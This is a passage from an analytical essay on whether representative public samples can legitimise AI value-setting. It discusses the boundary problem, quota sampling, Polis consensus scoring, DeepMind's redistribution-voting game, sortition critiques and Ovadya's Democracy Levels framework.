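*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) adds that Anthropic used one clause of the public constitution to train a model it released. It also lists Meta's Community Forums and Google DeepMind's STELA project among early experiments of this kind.

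### Can people vote on who should vote?

People can't settle which population the sample should represent by voting on it, because someone must first decide who can vote. Suppose a cooperative has 30 permanent workers and 10 seasonal ones, and wants to decide whether the seasonal workers should have a vote. Of the permanent workers, 12 are in favour and 18 are against. All the seasonal workers are in favour. If only the permanent workers vote, they exclude the seasonal workers by 18 votes to 12. If everyone votes, the seasonal workers are included by 22 votes to 18. Each electorate votes to keep its own membership, so neither result shows which electorate was right. An earlier vote to choose between the two would raise the same question.

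Political theorists call the question of which population to represent the boundary problem. It also arises in Ovadya and colleagues' description of a democratic process. The process begins with a question and a "constituent population" and ends with a decision, so someone has to define the population beforehand.

One reply is to choose the electorate by a principle instead of a vote, such as including everyone affected. But who is affected can depend on what the electorate decides. Kenyans will be affected if a developer offers its chatbot in Kenya, but may hardly notice if it doesn't. The developer could include everyone who would be affected by any of the options, but then whoever writes the options also chooses the electorate. Kenyans would get no vote on whether to charge American users $10 or $20 a month, unless someone added "launch in Kenya" as a third option. With no limit on the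 options, the electorate would grow to include almost everybody.

Another reply is that an imperfect electorate is acceptable as long as it can be corrected later. Only men had elected the British Parliament that gave some women the vote in 1918. The cooperative's permanent workers could admit the seasonal workers if four of those opposed changed their minds. At the highest of Ovadya and colleagues' levels of democratic control, the democratic system also decides when and how to hold democratic processes, so it could revise its own electorate. This is a good reason to repeat these exercises, because a single survey offers no opportunity for correction. But the people left out still have to wait for those already included to admit them.

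A developer can also check whether the choice of population matters by asking several populations the same question and comparing their answers. If large majorities of users, citizens and the world's population all wanted a chatbot to admit when it was unsure, the developer would not need to decide which group the sample should represent. It would need to decide in the invented example about grief, where the groups' answers differ.

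In OpenAI's study, participants largely agreed with the Model Spec on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These topics seem likely to divide populations too, although OpenAI compared people's rankings with its own rules and did not compare populations.

### Which characteristics should match?

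Once the organisers have chosen a population, they have to decide which of its characteristics the sample should match. Age and sex are easy to record, but matching them can leave a large error. In an invented example, the organisers accept only people who follow news about AI. Of these, 70 per cent want a chatbot to answer medical questions, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. Neither following the news nor opinion depends on age or sex, so matching the sample on both would not correct the overestimate of support.

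| | Population | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 50% | 50% |
| Women | 50% | 50% |
| Follow news about AI | 30% | 100% |
| Want the chatbot to answer medical questions | 49% | 70% |

The sample matches the population exactly on age and sex but overstates support by 21 points. Post-stratification by age and sex would not change the estimate, because the age and sex groups are already in the right proportions. Adding quotas for income and region would help only if income or region were related to following the news or to opinion.

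The lottery that Sana and colleagues used to choose raters has the same weakness. Two people who match on the seven quota characteristics have the same chance of selection, however much their opinions differ. The researchers also set no quotas for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say", so a panel could meet every quota without including any of them.

Organisers could add quotas for attitudes, such as trust in technology companies. They would first need a good random survey to find out how common each attitude is in the population. They can't set a quota for the opinion they are trying to measure, because they would need to know the result in advance.

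They can, however, look for groups with different opinions once people have voted. Polis groups participants by how they voted, regardless of their age or income, and it found two groups in Collective Constitutional AI. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

In this invented example, group A makes up 80 per cent of the sample.

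| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Whole sample agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95% | 50% | 86% | 0.48 |
| Second statement | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The organisers' threshold was about 0.72, so they would have kept only the second statement, although both have the same overall support. They chose the threshold to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which had 95.

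The formula does not use the sizes of the groups, so the scores are the same whether group B makes up 20 per cent of the sample or the 40 per cent it should. This method therefore tolerates an unbalanced sample better than a simple count of votes does. But the sample must contain enough members of a group for Polis to detect it. Ten people with an unusual view would probably end up in one of the two large groups. The organisers also could not check whether people of different races agreed, because the survey company's tools did not let them track race.

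Requiring agreement from both groups can also leave a question unanswered. One public statement put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the public constitution contains neither, and the choice is left to the developer or the model.

Even when a sample matches the population well, its members may not ask for a system that resembles them. Huang and colleagues compared their models' answers with Americans' responses to opinion surveys. The model trained on the public constitution scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower on similarity to every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. The researchers believe this is because the public had asked for impartiality, which led the model to decline more political questions.

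The sample's proportions matter less when developers want advice. The Harvard Gazette reports that Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official, about the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* also credits several Claude models as contributors. When W Magazine asked Askell who should have a say in Claude's values, she said she hoped to include the major religious groups and political perspectives in the United States, and then other countries.

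A dozen reviewers can notice what the writers have missed, even though they can't match the population of any country. One priest could point out that a grieving Catholic may want to talk about her faith. But Anthropic would still need a sample of users to find out how many would rather the chatbot didn't bring up faith.

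## Would a representative sample make the objective legitimate?

With a perfect random sample, researchers could learn which redistribution rule the population prefers in the game. Koster and colleagues go further and say the vote relieves AI researchers of the burden of choosing "a domain-specific objective". Whether a better sample would support this claim depends on how much the researchers still chose themselves.

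### What the researchers still chose

An engineer who wants a rule to make a group both rich and equal has to decide how much wealth to give up for a little more equality. The vote did spare Koster and colleagues that choice, because their system searched for whatever balance would win votes.

Other choices with moral content remained, and the researchers made all of them.

| Choice | Why it matters |
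|---|---|
| The game | Players got their coins by luck, which may make sharing look fairer than it would with earned money |
| The roles | With one head player and three tail players, the less well-off held three-quarters of the votes |
| The electorate | Only people on two websites could vote |
| The counting rule | A voter who stood to lose a lot counted the same as one who hardly noticed the difference |
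| The rivals | A rule that nobody put on the ballot could not win |

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) similarly argues that when raters disagree, training a chatbot on their combined ratings settles trade-offs between their values and hides how this was done.

A representative sample would improve only the selection of who votes. To hand over the other design choices, researchers would need to let participants reject the game, propose their own rules or ask for a different way of counting votes, and even then someone would have to write the first agenda.

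Koster and colleagues reply that they are offering a research method and do not support "AI government". They place their work in a tradition that separates developing a policy from implementing it, and leaves implementation to elected representatives. This is a good reply, because if a parliament debated HCRM and passed it, the permission would come from the parliament, and the votes of online participants would be one piece of evidence in the debate. The sample would still need to be good, but for the same reason any evidence should be.

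The reply is in tension with the claim that voting relieves researchers of a burden, because it leaves them as advisers who chose most of what went into their advice. Tacchetti and colleagues concede more in their 2025 review. They say researchers must choose how to combine preferences as well as whom to sample, and that the DeepMind team "imposed" majority rule. They also accept that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or leadership.

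### When the majority is the problem

Even in a perfect sample, with every minority included in the right proportion, the majority could outvote each of them. Koster and colleagues consider this danger, often called the tyranny of the majority, less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged ones.

That helps only if the minority that loses out is rich. HCRM is hardest on people who contribute less than about half of what they have. Outside the game, these could include a tenant who needs most of her income for rent and medicine. Players in the experiment had nothing else to spend their coins on, so none of them had a pressing need to keep them.

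A rich minority already has some protection, because head players can withhold their coins, as they did under the "rational" rule. The tenant has too little for withholding it to have a noticeable effect.

Koster and colleagues suggest changing the training objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. They don't say how, but one way would be to score a rule by its support in the group that likes it least.

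| | Tail players in favour | Head players in favour | All voters in favour | Lowest group's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule X | 70% | 20% | 57.5% | 20% |
| Rule Y | 55% | 50% | 53.8% | 50% |

Rule X scores higher under the democratic objective, and rule Y scores higher under the protective one. But the protective objective gives the richest quarter of the players almost a veto, because any rule that takes much from them will score badly. Someone therefore has to decide which minorities deserve this protection.

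Constitutional rights often avoid that problem by protecting everyone from certain kinds of treatment. The researchers could do the same by having the system seek votes only with rules that meet a fixed condition, such as that nobody gets back less than they put in. This condition would exclude HCRM, which pays almost nothing to a head player who contributes 4 coins out of 10. It would also exclude strict egalitarian sharing and the liberal egalitarian rule, since both can pay a head player less than he contributed. Of the four rules, only the libertarian one always passes. A condition meant to protect minorities can therefore leave little for the vote to decide.

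Protecting minorities takes a different objective or a different process, and a better sample can't replace either. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which discusses Koster and colleagues' work, lists the balance between majority rule and minority protection as an open research problem. It adds that public attitudes and laws change, so even a balance that everyone accepted today would need revisiting.

### Resemblance and permission

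The idea that a small group can represent a people because it resembles them is much older than AI. In 1789 the French politician Mirabeau compared a representative assembly to a map drawn to scale, which keeps the proportions of the land. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin called this descriptive representation. A lawyer provides a different kind, because she can represent a client she doesn't resemble at all, as long as the client hired her and can dismiss her.

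A panel that resembles the population has advantages. One that includes a wheelchair user is more likely to notice that a proposed bus route has no ramps. Landemore and other supporters of sortition argue that a varied group of ordinary people can pool knowledge that a narrower group of politicians or engineers lacks. Choosing members by lottery also gives a chance to people who would never stand for election, and makes it harder for a developer to fill the panel with its allies.

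In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes Pitkin's point that representation of this kind "entails neither authorization nor accountability". Authorisation means that the people have given someone the power to decide for them. Accountability means that they can demand an explanation afterwards and impose some penalty, such as voting the person out. On this view, DeepMind could learn from a perfect sample what the public thinks, which is what a research method needs, but the sample would not give it permission to decide for the public.

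In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, the political philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) objects to giving such panels the final say. She calls deference politically blind when people have no reason to expect the decision-maker to choose what they would have chosen themselves if they had the relevant information and time to think. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who knows nothing about pension law and follows her trade union's advice does not, because she knows what the union is trying to achieve.

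A representative panel does not remove this objection for people who know they are in the minority, even though it includes people like them. Suppose that 60 per cent of the population would favour a rule after thinking about it. A large random panel would almost certainly favour it too, so a citizen picked at random has a 60 per cent chance of agreeing with the panel. But someone who knows that she belongs to the other 40 per cent can expect the panel to decide against her. Lafont says the same about deferring to a majority of the whole citizenry, so on her view even a census would not remove the objection.

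Robert Goodin, one of the critics Lafont answers, mentions a proof that under certain conditions majority rule gives a voter the best chance of getting her way. Suppose three people vote between A and B, and each is equally likely to want either, whatever the others want. A voter loses only if both of the others disagree with her, so she gets her way 75 per cent of the time. If a lottery picked one of the three to decide alone, she would get her way 67 per cent of the time. Lafont accepts that someone who defers to the majority for this reason is not deferring blindly.

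But the proof offers little to people outside the panel. A fourth person with no vote gets her way 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than Lafont's coin. Having a vote also matters less as the electorate grows: with 1,001 voters of this kind, each gets her way only 51.3 per cent of the time. To have reason to trust a panel, an outsider needs evidence that its members share her interests, and matching the population's age and sex is weak evidence of that.

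Learning can widen the gap between a panel and the public, because a panel that studies a question for three months may change its mind while the public, which has not studied it, does not. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* describes Lafont's argument that rule by randomly selected people bypasses the wider public and so loses the changes that public debate could bring about.

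Lafont wants the people who impose a rule to justify it to everyone who must obey it, including those who lose the vote. She gives the example of a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. Even if the mother is certain that she is right, she owes him reasons that address his concerns, so that he can come to accept the rule himself. By this standard a vote share is no justification, because a loser learns from it only that other people disagreed with her. The DeepMind players could not have given the losers reasons either, since nobody had told the players what the rules were.

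HCRM is at least simple enough to explain and treats players the same whichever seat they occupy, so its designers could publish the whole rule and defend it. Tacchetti and colleagues see this kind of transparency as a source of legitimacy and warn that larger networks may lack it.

Authorisation is easier to obtain than agreement. A parliament could create a panel and define its powers by law, or the public could vote to create one. According to Lafont, Jane Mansbridge, another of her critics, holds that deference is not blind as long as citizens authorise a body and can later revoke its power. Lafont answers that citizens who handed every decision to a dictator would not live in a democracy just because they could change their minds later. Her comparison is convincing for a body that decides everything, but less so for a panel that decides how a chatbot should discuss grief while citizens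 keep their parliament, courts and newspapers.

Accountability is harder, because panel members serve only once. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on a blog about sortition, proposes pairing a chamber chosen by lottery with an elected one. The public could examine a bill when it reached the elected chamber and punish the politicians who passed it. This would answer much of the objection, but the accountability would come from the election, and drawing the panel more carefully would not add to it.

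### Does "democratic" promise too much?

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, describe Democratic AI as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. They think the research may well be valuable but object to its name, because democracy involves more than finding the most popular policy. They draw on three accounts of it:

- For Joseph Schumpeter, the people choose leaders in competitive elections, and the leaders govern.
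- For Robert Dahl, organised groups also press their members' interests between elections.
- For Jürgen Habermas and other deliberative democrats, citizens exchange reasons and may change their minds.

The DeepMind games had no candidates or organisations, and the players could not talk to one another. A representative sample would not have changed any of this.

This complaint about the word is fair, but the researchers could rename their method and keep every result. Renaming it would not address the critics' other worry, that companies with the data, computing power and expertise will make more and more political choices while the label reassures the public, with oligarchy as the likely result.

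Adding one missing element may not satisfy such critics. The Habermas Machine lets people state opinions and criticise drafts, but an article in Communications of the ACM still argues that it dilutes democracy because it uses only parts of the theories it builds on.

Farrell and his co-author, Hahrie Han, see democracy as a struggle over power between groups that expect to meet again. They argue that this expectation gives the losers a reason to keep taking part and the winners a reason to compromise. Farrell points out that a citizens' panel has usually dissolved before the public learns what it decided, so there is nobody left to complain to or bargain with. He also notes that when OpenAI invited proposals for democratic input, it asked how a chatbot should treat public figures and disputed views, but not who should decide on the release of new models or who should get the money.

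The American debate over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys shows that a public involved over many years can reach agreement without a random sample. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they had to make room for patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness. Agreement took a decade and did not please everyone, though most of those involved could accept it. But this approach favours people who already have an organisation, or the time to join one. Random selection can reach a night-shift cleaner who has neither, so there is a case for using both.

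Johannes Himmelreich doubts that ordinary people need to take part in designing AI systems. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, summarise his argument and reply to it. He argues that participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions. Coercion or pervasive effects on people's lives could provide one, but he argues that AI systems add neither to the institutions that use them. If a tax office used HCRM, for example, the coercion would come from the tax office, which already answers to an elected government. He does favour a deliberative form of democratic control over AI.

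Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that hospitals, banks and courts now rely on AI so heavily that nobody can opt out, which is also a form of coercion. They also argue that we can't separate a system's effects from those of the society around it, because its design builds in a view of what is fair. The second argument is stronger, because a bank's customers can't choose which definition of a fair loan its software applies, even if the bank obeys every law. Being unable to opt out is a very broad test that the electricity grid would also meet, and it doesn't show whether people need a say in the design or a good regulator.

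Both sides accept that not everyone has to take part. Maas and Moreno Inglés use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation, which runs from no influence, through non-binding consultation, to shared or full control. They support representative groups, provided that these groups have real power, including the power to refuse a system altogether. DeepMind's voters could choose between two referees but could not refuse both.

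Kazeev and Phan (2026) would object even to a vote with perfect turnout. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, they argue that the legitimacy of a process is distinct from the quality of the norms it produces. Majorities, for example, have often endorsed discrimination. Kazeev and Phan would require every AI system to meet minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would let people's values shape its behaviour only where those standards are met.

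They cite surveys in which a majority view would fail this test. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. Some of their other figures describe what people do or tolerate, which may not be what they would vote for. About 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, but only about 30 per cent of adults believe that physical punishment is necessary. The 68 per cent of Europeans who agree that bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services may well be criticising the practice rather than endorsing it.

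Kazeev and Phan are right to separate the two questions, but the separation also counts against their own proposal, because people with no right to impose a norm can still produce a good one, just as a good process can produce a bad one. They say that benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. A government institute answers to ministers, but a company that writes its own benchmark has no more permission from the public than DeepMind's researchers had. *Justice After Identity* (2026) combines the two concerns by treating alignment as a problem of justified governance, in which matching the majority's values is not enough if those values place serious burdens on a minority.

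### How much power changes hands

Ovadya and colleagues defend democratic AI by treating democracy as a matter of degree. They call a process democratic if its participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage. The vote within a DeepMind group qualifies because each of the four players had the same influence over the choice of referee. It is harder to say how much power the process has over anything else. Their Democracy Levels framework, modelled partly on the scale for self-driving cars, grades how much of an organisation's decision-making power passes to a democratic process.

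| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the organisation decides alone | A company writes its own rules on AI persuasion |
| 1 | Informs the organisation's decision | Collective Constitutional AI; Meta's Community Forums |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation uses a veto procedure fixed in advance | Collective Constitutional AI, if Anthropic had fixed such a procedure |
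| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The same exercise, if Anthropic had promised to adopt the result |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that a preset condition triggers | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold democratic processes | A system of bodies that check one another |

The two Meta examples show that power and representativeness do not always go together. Meta intends its Community Forums to be representative, but they only inform its decisions, and a better sample would not give them more power. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on posts, although it was not designed to represent the public.

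Democratic AI is hard to place on this scale. The votes were binding only inside the game, where they set the odds for the last four rounds. DeepMind remained free to change the rule, ignore it or train another. As an influence on public policy, the exercise reached level 1 at most.

The levels don't measure how important a decision is. A binding vote on a chatbot's tone could rank above a forum that only advises on whether to release a dangerous model. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask what a process has authority over, and whether the organisation can bind itself legally or technically. They think the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision has large effects that outsiders can't reasonably avoid. By that test, the case for a democratic process is stronger for a public tax based on HCRM than for a profit-sharing scheme whose members can leave.

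The framework doesn't recommend the highest level for everything. If participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if someone can manipulate the process, a binding vote commits everyone to a poor decision. A representative sample helps make it safe for the organisation to transfer power, but the organisation still has to do so.

### Whether the losers would accept it

Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether the public knows about a process and accepts its result. This is a factual question, separate from whether people should accept the result, since a dishonest process with good publicity might still be well known and widely accepted.

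*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), which favours moving control from developers to "a representative public", says Anthropic's experiment showed that a public constitution can be at least as legitimate as a developer's. The experiment can't support that claim because Huang and colleagues compared how the trained models behaved, which doesn't show whether Americans who took no part would accept the constitution.

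A survey experiment could test acceptance more directly. Researchers would ask people which of two rules they prefer, then tell them which one a developer will use. They would randomly assign each person to read that the company's engineers, volunteers from a task website, or a representative panel chose the rule, then ask whether the person accepts it. People who got the rule they wanted would probably accept it whoever had chosen it, so the researchers would compare the answers of people who didn't.

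This makes the experiment large. If about half of people accept the rule, the researchers would need roughly 1,570 disappointed people for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in acceptance between two versions. Three versions would need about 9,400 respondents if half of them were disappointed. Further versions could vary the description of the panel, for instance by saying that it matched the population on age and sex, or on political views as well.

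People can say in a survey that they accept a rule without giving anything up, so their behaviour would be a better measure. Researchers could run the investment game again under one fixed rule and tell some groups that a representative panel had chosen it, and others that engineers had. If head players withheld fewer coins when they believed that the panel had chosen the rule, the panel's composition would have mattered to the players with the most to lose.
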